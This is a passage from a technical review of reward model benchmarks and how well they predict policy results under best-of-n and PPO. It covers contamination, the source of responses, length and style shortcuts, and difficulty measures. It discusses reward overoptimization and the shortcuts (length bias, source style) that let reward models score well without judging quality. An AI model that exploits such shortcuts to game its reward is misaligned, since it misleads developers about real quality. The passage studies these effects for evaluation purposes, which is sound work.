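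| Policy results on | Chat accuracy | Hard chat accuracy | Code accuracy | Maths accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best-of-n* | | | | | |
| Chat | **0.529** | 0.682 | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| Hard chat | 0.493 | **0.682** | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.655 |
| Code | 0.504 | 0.634 | **0.717** | 0.456 | 0.646 |
| Maths | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.244 | **0.610** | 0.282 |
| Safety | 0.515 | 0.705 | 0.521 | 0.497 | **0.687** |
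| *PPO* | | | | | |
| Chat | **0.349** | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.192 | 0.611 |
| Hard chat | 0.314 | **0.484** | 0.434 | 0.202 | 0.576 |
| Code | 0.384 | 0.450 | **0.527** | 0.371 | 0.459 |
| Maths | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.238 | **0.145** | 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.359 | 0.521 | 0.442 | 0.332 | **0.533** |

Under best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on code predicts code results at 0.717 and its accuracy on maths predicts maths results at 0.610, but its accuracy on code predicts maths results at only 0.244. RewardBench averages maths and code into a single Reasoning score, which hides this difference. A developer who cares about maths needs maths prompts in the evaluation set.

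Matching the prompts matters less outside maths. Accuracy on hard chat predicts results on ordinary chat better than accuracy on ordinary chat does (correlations of 0.682 and 0.529). The responses were new, so the misleading answers that RewardBench pairs with the hard chat prompts don't explain this difference. The small number of ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench, only 358, may partly explain it. The correlations for ordinary chat also varied the most when Wen and colleagues redrew the responses.

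Under PPO, accuracy in the same category is still the best predictor only for code and safety results. Safety accuracy is the best predictor in four of the five rows, and the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results is 0.145. On average, same-category correlations are 0.13 higher than cross-category ones under best-of-n, but only 0.03 higher under PPO.

Individual cells are not very reliable, because they all come from the same ten reward models. Even if the 90 pairs of reward models were independent, the interval around 0.145 would run from −0.06 to 0.34, so safety accuracy may not really predict maths results better than maths accuracy does. The contrast between the two halves of the table is more reliable than any single cell.

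### Do prompt types influence each other during PPO?

Wen and colleagues suggest that the pattern may not hold because different types of prompts influence each other during PPO. This is plausible in principle. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and picks each response separately, so a reward model's mistakes on safety prompts can't affect the answer to a maths problem. But PPO trains one set of weights on all the prompts, so an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

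An equation that Shang and colleagues use to study RL shows what this influence depends on. They analyse a simplified policy in which each response has a feature vector $\phi$, and the product of $\phi$ with the policy's parameters $\theta$ determines the response's probability. They consider a single prompt, but the equation extends directly to several:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle=\sum_{x'}p(x')\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x')\,A(x',z)\,\langle\phi(x',z),\phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

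The left side is the rate at which training pushes response $y$ to prompt $x$ up or down. On the right, $p(x')$ is how often prompt $x'$ occurs in training, $\pi(z\mid x')$ is the probability of response $z$ to it, and $A$ is that response's advantage. The last factor measures how similar the two responses are in the policy's features. So every prompt in the training mix can affect every other. A prompt has the most influence when it is common, its advantages are large and its responses resemble those to other prompts.

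The correlations only partly fit this explanation. Code makes up about a third of RewardBench's pairs and safety about a quarter, so if frequency mattered most, code accuracy should be the best predictor for the other categories. Safety prompts might have larger advantages, since refusing and complying differ so much, but Wen and colleagues don't report advantages by category.

Safety accuracy was also a good predictor under best-of-n, where prompts can't influence each other. It predicted chat results at 0.657, well ahead of chat accuracy. This may be because safety accuracy is a good gauge of how noisy a reward model's training labels were. Wen and colleagues' reward models differ only in their share of flipped training labels. Of the eight public datasets in the training pool, two (PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF) deal with harmlessness as well as helpfulness, while none is devoted to maths.

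The influence of safety prompts also doesn't explain why no category predicts maths results well under PPO. If safety prompts affected the maths answers, safety accuracy should predict maths results about as well as the other results, but it reaches only 0.313. Noise in the outcome could be a better explanation. The normalised drop ratio divides by the gain from training on the golden reward, and PPO may have improved maths answers very little even with that reward. A gain of 0.05 gives a ratio of 0.5 if the golden gain was 0.10, but 2.5 if it was 0.02. Wen and colleagues do report more extreme ratios under PPO than under best-of-n.

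A direct test would run PPO on one category at a time. If maths accuracy then predicted maths results, mixing the prompts would be the likely cause. Testing ten reward models on five categories would take 50 training runs. The closest existing evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who worked only in mathematics. One of their benchmark designs correlated with PPO results at 0.91 and another at 0.06. Both consisted of maths problems, so maths accuracy can predict maths results under PPO, but matching the category of prompt is not enough.

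For now, a team that runs PPO on mixed prompts should use an evaluation set that covers the whole mix. The team shouldn't expect a reward model's score in one category to predict the policy's results in that category.

### Rewording the prompts

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompts in the evaluation set differ from those in the RL test set. They had GPT-4o change a growing share of the evaluation prompts and left the RL test set unchanged. In one version GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, and in the other it replaced them with new prompts of the same category.

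Rewording the prompts had little effect on the correlation between accuracy and results under best-of-n, but under PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew.

This is hard to reconcile with the results by category. If it barely matters under PPO whether accuracy comes from maths or safety prompts, a change of wording shouldn't matter much either. One possible reason for the decline is that both sets of instructions required GPT-4o to turn any safety-related prompt into a safe one. A dangerous request could therefore become harmless, and the evaluation set would lose some of the prompts that best predicted PPO results. Repeating the experiment without the safety prompts would show how much of the decline this explains.

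PPO results may also depend on how the reward model scores the exact prompts used in training. Here, training and testing used the same RewardBench prompts, so each reworded prompt made the evaluation set less similar to both. Shang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since accuracy on the RL training prompts predicted RL results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

### Contamination

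The simplest way to match the prompts is to take them from the RL test set, but this risks contamination, where information about the test leaks into the system being tested. For example, a team might choose its reward model by how well it recognises correct answers to problems from MATH, then report its policy's best-of-n score on the same problems. A reward model that has memorised the answers will do well on the benchmark and also pick the right responses in the test, so the correlation between the two scores will look excellent even if the reward model is poor at judging new problems.

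Malik and colleagues see this risk in the part of PPE that uses correctness checks, because its prompts come from five tests that developers already use to evaluate policies, including MATH. For RewardBench 2, they wanted prompts that developers hadn't seen. About 70% are unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, collected with their consent through the WildChat project. They sorted these questions by quality and topic, with classifiers and by hand, and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used policy tests. They kept 1,865 of about 3,000 candidate prompts. The 450 safety prompts are not new, since they come from CoCoNot, a dataset on when a model should decline a request.

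Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, and these scores indicate how much unseen prompts change the models' ranking. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by flipping training labels. Such outliers can inflate a correlation, so the last column gives the correlation without them, calculated from the individual scores.

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Correlation with RewardBench 2, all 17 | Without the three bad models |
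|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly existing tests | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PPE, correctness | Five existing tests | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | Chatbot Arena users | 0.89 | 0.46 |

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 rank the 14 decent models similarly, although RewardBench reuses prompts and RewardBench 2 mostly doesn't. The agreement is much weaker with PPE's human preferences, where the prompts also come from real users but the labels are votes. For these models, the kind of judgement a benchmark tests mattered more than whether its prompts were new.

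New prompts probably matter more when comparing models from different developers. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for outside models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained. They take this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

An evaluation set can match the RL test set without sharing any items with it. The most direct way is to split one pool of prompts at random between the two sets. Prompts from the same conversation or template should go in the same set, because otherwise near-copies end up in both. Frick and colleagues got a similar match by taking both sets from Chatbot Arena, where visitors keep typing new prompts.

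Another option is to test the same skill with different content. For its instruction-following prompts, RewardBench 2 takes a real user's question and adds a constraint, such as answering without the letter u. The types of constraint come from IFBench, a test for policies, but the combinations are new.

Sometimes it is easier to replace the test set than to change the benchmark's prompts. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) drew the instructions in *IF-RewardBench* from sources including 14 existing instruction-following benchmarks, which made those benchmarks unsuitable for validating it. So they ran best-of-8 sampling on fresh instructions from a chat platform. Across 15 judge models, scores on *IF-RewardBench* correlated more strongly with the best-of-8 results than scores on earlier benchmarks did.

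These methods keep the type of prompt but change the specific prompts, as in the experiment where GPT-4o wrote new prompts of the same category. Because of the decline under PPO in that experiment, even a well-matched new evaluation set is worth checking against some RL runs. Under best-of-n, using separate prompts seems to do little harm.

### Which domains of RewardBench 2 predict which tasks

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against policy results by running best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models on seven tests of mathematics, code, instruction following, factual recall, general reasoning and chat. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average results at 0.87. Fisher's formula gives a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91, much narrower than the intervals for the experiments with nine or ten reward models. The true uncertainty is larger, because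 many of the 113 share a base model or training data. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The maths domain was an especially good predictor of results on two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on HumanEval+, a coding test. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, maths accuracy predicted code results at only 0.456 under best-of-n. The difference could come from the reward models. Malik and colleagues used several base models and kinds of training data, and found that the base model had an overwhelming effect on maths accuracy. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct even beat ones with 70 billion parameters in maths. A base model that is good at maths is often good at code too, which would link the two among reward models with different base models, but not among Wen and colleagues' ten, which all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

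Of all the domains, Factuality had the highest correlation overall. Malik and colleagues' explanation is that spotting false statements helps with many tasks. Yet the two tests that RewardBench 2 predicted least well were PopQA, which tests factual recall, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. Results on these two also correlated weakly with results on the remaining tests, so they may depend on skills that the other tests don't need. A domain and a test that sound alike may still require different things from a reward model, and only the measured correlation can show whether they match.

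The Focus domain and the Ties domain, which tests how reward models score several equally correct answers, both had low correlations with the results. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests measures these skills directly. That is a fair defence, but each domain still counts for a sixth of the final score. A team whose RL test set resembles those seven tests would probably get a better prediction by giving the two domains less weight.

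The choice of policy also affects these correlations. Malik and colleagues sampled responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT because stronger models gave too few wrong responses for reward models to distinguish from right ones. With a stronger policy, the same domains might be much less predictive unless the test prompts were also harder. For PPO, they report only an average over nine tasks, so there is no comparable breakdown by domain.

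### Specialised benchmarks

Several recent benchmarks cover a single field, on the theory that prompts closer to the RL test set give better predictions. *ToolRM* (2025) introduces FC-RewardBench for tool calling, where a language model writes calls to software functions. Across 11 reward models, the average correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-32 results was 0.84. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which of six language models generated the responses. Three of the reward models were built for tool calling and eight were general. A large gap between the two groups would produce a high correlation even if the benchmark couldn't rank the models within either group.

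*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) matched the benchmark to the test as closely as possible. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. The chosen response covers these points and the rejected one avoids them, though human raters found the rejected response only somewhat less accurate and helpful. Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to improve a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters. They tested the policy on the benchmark's own questions, and a judge model checked whether its answers covered the same points. The table gives the Spearman correlations for this benchmark and for two earlier sets of personal preferences.

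| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.086 | 0.029 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.257 | 0.371 |

These numbers don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is "highly predictive". A random ranking of six reward models would reach a correlation of 0.371 or more about a quarter of the time. The result also depends heavily on individual models. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but produced the second-best policy under both methods. Removing it raises the PPO correlation to 0.90, while removing InternLM2-7B instead, which came first on the benchmark and in both tests, lowers it to −0.10.

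Ma and colleagues defend the small sample of six reward models by noting that each model's accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, which gives margins of about 3 points. The accuracies are therefore fairly precise, but the margins don't measure how the correlation would change with six other reward models.

The PPO results look unstable. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but only 0.02 on questions about society, down from 0.14 before training. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have contributed to the instability. If the results would change a lot from one training run to the next, a benchmark can't predict them, whichever prompts it uses.

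The comparison in *PRMB*, the benchmark for counselling dialogue, is more informative because it includes a general benchmark, RewardBench 2. PRMB's Spearman correlation with best-of-16 results on held-out counselling prompts was 0.700, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. PRMB's chosen responses are the original counsellors' replies, and the test used BERTScore, an automatic similarity score, to compare the selected response with a reference counsellor's reply. PRMB and the test therefore both favour reward models that prefer replies like the counsellors' own. Since PRMB had this advantage as well as matching prompts, its lead of 0.067 over a benchmark with no counselling section is small.

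Establishing such a lead would also take far more than nine reward models. Each benchmark would need about 530 if it had its own sample, and fewer if both benchmarks scored the same models. So the evidence that specialised prompts improve predictions is still weak, except perhaps for fields like maths, where accuracy on other prompts predicted best-of-n results poorly. Before writing thousands of new pairs, a team could run best-of-n sampling with its candidate reward models on a few hundred prompts from its own field. If a general benchmark ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as those results, a specialised one may add little.

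## Choosing where the responses come from

Every prompt in an evaluation set needs responses for the reward model to compare. Most benchmarks collect them from several language models, and sometimes from people, and use the same responses regardless of which policy the reward model will train. The alternative is to sample the responses from that policy.

The argument for drawing a benchmark's responses from the policy is that the reward model scores only the policy's responses during RL. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy can mislead when a benchmark's responses differ substantially from the policy's. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the responses are polished but only 55% when they are clumsy. If 80% of the pairs in a benchmark are polished, its accuracy there is 83%. If 80% of the pairs it scores in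 training are clumsy, its accuracy falls to 62%. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point formally for alignment tests in general.

Shang and colleagues prove a related result for their simplified policy. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of responses on which the reward model and the golden reward disagree. Training on one reward or the other gives nearly the same policy if the starting policy's probability of producing a response in $\mathcal{Z}$ is small enough:

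$$\pi_{\theta_0}(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest disagreement, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $T$ is the training time. The two policies then differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the probability they assign to any set of responses. With $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is about 5 in a million at $T = 1$ and 2 in ten billion at $T = 2$. The guarantee covers only responses that the policy almost never gives, and it weakens quickly as $T$ grows. This is a reason to leave such responses out of an evaluation set, but not to exclude a response just because another model wrote it.

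A benchmark only has to rank the reward models correctly. If every reward model's accuracy fell by the same 21 points between the benchmark and training, the benchmark would overstate their accuracy but still identify the best one. The source of the responses matters for prediction when it affects some reward models' accuracy more than others'.

### Responses from the policy itself

Wen and colleagues tested the idea directly. They had the policy (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and three other models answer the RewardBench prompts, then measured accuracy separately on each model's answers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of the golden gain that the policies kept, along with its spread over 64 redraws of the answers.

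| Source of the responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |

For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation, but their lead over the original mixture was smaller than the variation from resampling them. For best-of-n, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation. The argument for on-policy responses would suggest the reverse, because the reward model scores responses from exactly the sampled distribution in best-of-n, but only at the start of training in PPO.

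The quality of the responses may explain this better than their source. RewardBench pairs a good response with a flawed one. Two samples from the same model are often about equally good, and accuracy on near-ties is not very informative. Ranking the four models by how well their responses predict results also gives opposite orders for best-of-n and PPO. Responses from Vicuna, generally the weakest of the four, predicted best-of-n results best and PPO results worst. Wen and colleagues concluded that the rank of the responses matters more than which model wrote them.

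However, their experiment was unlikely to show an effect of the source, because random label flips don't teach a reward model to favour one model's writing. Reward models trained on different responses are a harder test.

Razin and colleagues built five such reward models for a small policy, Pythia-2.8B. They varied the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy itself. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled all the pairs. They then trained the policy on each reward model with RLOO. The last column of the table ranks the reward models by the policy's gain in golden reward after one pass through the prompts. This order follows from the rank correlations they report.

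| On-policy share of the training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by golden gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 5 |

The two accuracies rank the reward models in nearly opposite orders. A team choosing by accuracy on UltraFeedback responses would have picked the worst of the five. The Spearman correlation with the golden gain is 0.60 for on-policy accuracy and −0.30 for off-policy accuracy. The average of the two accuracies has a correlation of 0.70 and is highest for the best reward model, so responses from other models may still help predict the gain.

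Razin and colleagues' own figures are lower, at 0.20 and −0.54, because they include a sixth reward model. It ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores, so it trained the policy slowly. Five reward models is also a very small sample. The models trained on more on-policy data also spread their scores more widely over the policy's responses, which speeds up training by itself, so on-policy accuracy may not fully explain the results.

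Still, the contrast with Wen and colleagues' result makes sense. Almost any responses can distinguish reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, but if the models differ in which kind of response they score accurately, the evaluation set must include the kind that the policy writes. Developers comparing public reward models, which are trained on varied data, are probably closer to the second case.

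### How length and style give the answer away

The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can also come from different sources, which lets a reward model score well without judging quality. Kim and colleagues could isolate this effect in mathematics because they could change the source of the solutions and still use an answer key to determine which were correct.

Their eight simplest designs pair one correct solution with one wrong solution for each problem. The correct solution is either the human-written one from MATH500 or GPT-4o's rewrite of it. The wrong one comes from a GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench), from Gemma2-27B, from Qwen1.5-7B, or from a model picked at random from a pool of more than ten. The table shows how well each design's scores track γ (their measure of overoptimization) and the PPO results for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The PPO column is calculated from the individual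 scores of ten reward models.

| Design | Correct solution | Wrong solution | r² with γ, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r² with γ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | r² with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | Human | Gemma2-27B | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | Human | Qwen1.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| D | Human | Random model | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| E | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
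| F | GPT-4o rewrite | Gemma2-27B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| G | GPT-4o rewrite | Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| H | GPT-4o rewrite | Random model | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Rewriting the correct solutions improved the prediction in every pairing. Design H predicts PPO results fairly well even though none of the responses came from either policy. So on-policy responses aren't necessary for a good prediction, at least in maths.

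Much of the problem with human solutions is their length. People skip steps and do arithmetic in their heads, so their solutions average 219 tokens, while machine-written ones spell out each step and average 407. To see why this matters, suppose a reward model adds $a$ points for a correct answer and $b$ points per token. It ranks a pair correctly when

$$a + b\,(\ell_c - \ell_r) > 0,$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. Take a reward model that ignores correctness, so that $a = 0$. If the correct solution is always shorter, this reward model scores 100% when it prefers short answers and 0% when it prefers long ones. If either solution is equally likely to be the longer one, it scores 50% whichever way its preference runs.

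Something similar happened with the small OpenAssistant reward model, which had the worst γ. It scored 95.1% on design A, tied for third among the 14 reward models. Its score fell to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions and the wrong ones stayed the same. It scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing, against wrong solutions from random models. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of length bias.

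Another weak reward model, GRM-Gemma-2B, had the opposite problem. It scored 27.3% on design D, so it usually preferred a wrong machine-written solution to a correct human one. It scored 98.4% on design E, the second-highest result. A score far below 50% is a warning, because noise alone would only pull the score towards 50%.

By contrast, the scores of the two reward models that did best in best-of-n sampling changed by at most 1.2 points in any pairing when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions. A developer can easily run the same check by having a language model rewrite the chosen responses and scoring them again. A reward model can pass this check without being good, though. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's score never changed by more than 3 points, but the model ranked only sixth of 14 in best-of-64 sampling with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

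### One source or many

Taking the wrong solutions from several models predicted γ better than taking them from any single model, but only when the correct solutions had been rewritten. With rewritten correct solutions and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across four single sources and was 0.82 for the random mixture. A second random draw gave the same result. With human-written correct solutions, r² was 0.25 for the mixture and ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 for single sources. Adding sources does little to help if the correct and wrong solutions in each pair already look different.

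A likely reason for the benefit is that reward models favor some models' writing over others'. This bias shifts a reward model's score on every pair when the responses come from one source, but partly cancels when they come from many. Kim and colleagues argue that diverse responses also match how people use reward models, which have to score text from many language models. A public reward model does so over its lifetime, but in any one RL run it scores a single policy.

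A diverse set needs different responses rather than new versions of the same one. RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways reward models, includes a concise, a detailed and a markdown version of each response. Kim and colleagues compared this approach with collecting responses from different models. They measured diversity as one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors representing their meaning.

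| Responses | Three styles of one response | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of correct solutions | 0.0107 | 0.0151 |
| Diversity of wrong solutions | 0.0056 | 0.0265 |

The difference is much larger for wrong solutions, and one of the paper's examples shows why. The problem asks for the smallest positive $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube, which is 900. All three styles of the wrong solution contain the same mistake and give 450, while the wrong solutions from three different models give 120, 225 and 3. Restyling therefore tests the reward model on the same mistake three times, although a policy in training can make many different ones.

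With GPT-4o's rewrite as the correct solution and three wrong ones to beat, r² with γ was 0.21 for the restyled solutions and 0.92 for those from different models. Kim and colleagues also tested whether length differences between the styles caused the poor prediction, using a design with three styles for both the correct and the wrong solutions. Comparing only solutions in the same style lowered r² from 0.41 to 0.34, so they concluded that the problem was restyling itself.

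They then applied their approach to code and safety, drawing three good and three bad responses per prompt from various models. In both fields, these scores correlated better with best-of-16 results across nine reward models than RewardBench or RM-Bench scores did.

But mixing models creates another shortcut, because some models write more of the good responses than others. In the safety set, Claude 3 Sonnet supplied 11.6% of the good responses and 1.3% of the bad ones, while Dolphin-2.0-Mistral-7B supplied 11.3% of the good and 23.5% of the bad. If good and bad responses were drawn independently with the published shares, a judge given only the name of the model behind each response could rank about 69% of pairs correctly. A reward model that favours Claude's style would therefore score higher without recognising harmful content. One solution is to take both responses in a pair from the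 same model and use different models for different prompts.

### Sampling every response from one model

PPE's correctness sets follow this plan. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses from a single model and marked each as right or wrong with an automatic check. The four models they used were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and the open-weight Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The wrong responses contain mistakes the models made naturally, whereas some earlier benchmarks created wrong responses by deliberately damaging good ones. Knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help identify the right ones, because the same model wrote all the responses to a prompt.

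Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. This removes very easy prompts and multiple-choice questions where a model occasionally guesses the right letter after nonsensical reasoning. But during training, the policy still gets some prompts wrong every time, and the correctness sets can't measure how the reward model's preferences among those wrong answers affect the policy's updates.

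Comparing responses from a single model doesn't remove every shortcut either. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges responses only by their length. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of the five tests, about what a well-balanced set should give. On MBPP-Plus, a coding test, it scored 31%. Reversing its choices would give about 69%, higher than all but one of the 15 reward and judge models that Frick and colleagues list. Such a baseline takes minutes to run, and it's worth running on each domain because PPE's average of 46% hides the problem with code.

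Comparing responses from the same model did not predict training results better here. Across the nine reward models, the correlation with the policies' Arena scores is about 0.60 for average accuracy on the correctness sets, which compare responses from the same model, and 0.71 for accuracy on the human preference pairs, whose responses come from 20 models. With nine reward models, that difference could easily be chance.

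The comparison changes the labels as well as the source of the responses. Human votes determined both the preference labels and the Arena scores, while the correctness sets are labeled only by whether the answer is right. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, correlations with the human preference data fell slightly and those with the correctness sets didn't change. Part of the preference pairs' advantage may therefore come from voters' taste in style. None of the four models was the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the experiment doesn't test on-policy responses directly.

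### Responses change during training

Even a set of responses sampled from the policy is on-policy only at the start of RL. Frick and colleagues chose 32 responses per prompt partly because selecting the best of them shifts the policy about as far as PPO does. The formula for best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence of $\ln 32 - 31/32$, or about 2.5. But RL can shift the policy the same distance in a different direction, because it can make rare responses common, while best-of-32 can only return responses that the original policy already gives fairly often.

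Some 2026 studies have followed a fixed judge through training to see whether it stays accurate. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested a frozen critic on 1,024 of the policy's responses at several training steps. It measured AUC, the probability that the critic scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one. In runs where the policy stayed healthy, AUC showed no significant trend. In one run, it fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, while the share of responses the policy finished fell from 36% to 2%. The critic had never been fitted on unfinished responses.

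The cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect responses was less stable, moving between 0.33 and 0.64 even in healthy runs. An early on-policy test may therefore remain a good guide to how the critic ranks responses, but not to what a particular score means.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that a reward could also stay calibrated. The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B and checked all 25,600 sampled answers in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. These results are encouraging, but the runs were short and the reward only had to estimate whether an answer was correct.

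*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found less reassuring results when it compared generative reward models that reason before judging with ones that only give a verdict. The reasoning models did better on a fixed evaluation set, but the verdict-only models usually trained better policies, as scored by a golden reward model. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at an Elo rating of 1048 when the judge reasoned and 1013 when it didn't.

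This reversal could mean that reasoning models perform worse as the policy's responses change, but the paper treats that as a hypothesis. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one by RL and the other by supervised fine-tuning. The golden reward model's preferences may also shift on unfamiliar responses. A clearer test would score both kinds of judge on responses saved at several points in training, with correctness checks as the golden reward.

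No fixed set of responses can be on-policy throughout training for every reward model, because each reward model trains the policy to produce different responses. A team that has already run RL on a similar policy could bring the set closer to on-policy by adding responses from later checkpoints, ideally from runs with more than one reward model. If they all came from runs with the same reward model, the set would mostly contain responses which that model overrates, and reward models with different weaknesses would look better than they are.

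## Grading and mixing pairs by difficulty

Pair difficulty is how hard it is to tell the chosen response from the rejected one. An excellent answer paired with a poor one is easier to judge than the same answer paired with a good one. Nearly every reward model gets the easiest pairs right and scores near chance on the hardest, so benchmark designers have to decide how many pairs of each difficulty to include. They also need to measure difficulty, and the available measures don't always agree.

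### Ways to measure difficulty

If an experiment has a golden reward, researchers can use it to rank all the responses to a prompt and record the ranks of the two in each pair. Ranks 3 and 5 usually make a harder pair than ranks 3 and 35. Ranks also show whether a pair comes from the top or the bottom of the list, which a single difficulty number would not. They don't show how far apart the two golden rewards are, since neighbouring responses may have almost identical rewards or very different ones.

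Without a golden reward, a strong reward model can be used to estimate difficulty. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, used the score gap $|r(y_1) - r(y_2)|$ under a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They checked it on summaries for which human annotators had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9, and the gap grew with the annotators' confidence. But the score gap also reflects the reward model's biases. If the model scores long answers higher, two equally good answers of different lengths will look like an easy pair.

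Lin and colleagues also set difficulty by how they generated the responses, which avoids scoring every pair. To make easy pairs, they prompted a language model for one deliberately good response and one deliberately bad one. Hard pairs were two ordinary samples, and medium pairs combined an ordinary sample with a deliberately good or bad response. They used these pairs to train reward models. In an evaluation set, the prompting could leave differences in style that reveal which response is meant to be better.

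Another measure of difficulty is how often other models get a pair wrong. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) used it to build *Agent-RewardBench*, which tests judges of AI agents that work with images as well as text. They made ten candidate pairs for each query, had three small models judge every pair in both orders, and kept pairs of medium or high difficulty. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for other models.

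This kind of filtering biases the benchmark against the models used as filters. Pixtral-12B, one of the three, came last of the twelve models on the finished benchmark and scored 18.9% on web planning, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that the filter selected pairs this model got wrong, though small models would probably have scored low anyway. Teams that filter this way should leave the filter models, and probably their close relatives, out of the final ranking.

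Judges' scores on Agent-RewardBench correlated at 0.98 with task success when the judges guided a search on 100 web tasks. The correlation covers only five judges, and Men and colleagues didn't compare it with the correlation for unfiltered pairs, so it isn't evidence that the filtering helped.

Pass rates, the share of sampled responses that are correct, are the easiest measure to obtain when answers can be checked automatically. Frick and colleagues, for example, applied pass-rate cut-offs of 10% and 90% to their prompts. But a pass rate measures how hard the prompt is for the model answering it, so a problem that the model solves half the time can still produce an easy pair if the wrong answer contains an obvious mistake.

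Difficulty is also different from usefulness. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two. In its four-parameter form, a model of ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly with probability

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty, $a$ is its discriminability (how sharply it separates weak from strong models), $c$ is the success rate from guessing, and $d$ is the highest success rate that any model can reach. Take two preference pairs with $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$. If $a = 2$, a weak reward model with $\theta = 0$ gets the pair right 56% of the time and a strong one with $\theta = 2$ gets it right 94% of the time. If $a = 0.3$, the figures are 71% and 79%. The two pairs are equally difficult by this definition, but the first is much more useful.

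*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimates these properties for the questions in 11 language model benchmarks. It calls $d$ feasibility and treats a low value as a sign that an item may be ambiguous. In a preference pair, a low $d$ could also mean that the label is wrong. Estimating four numbers per pair requires results from many reward models, so the method suits established benchmarks better than new ones.

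### Style against substance

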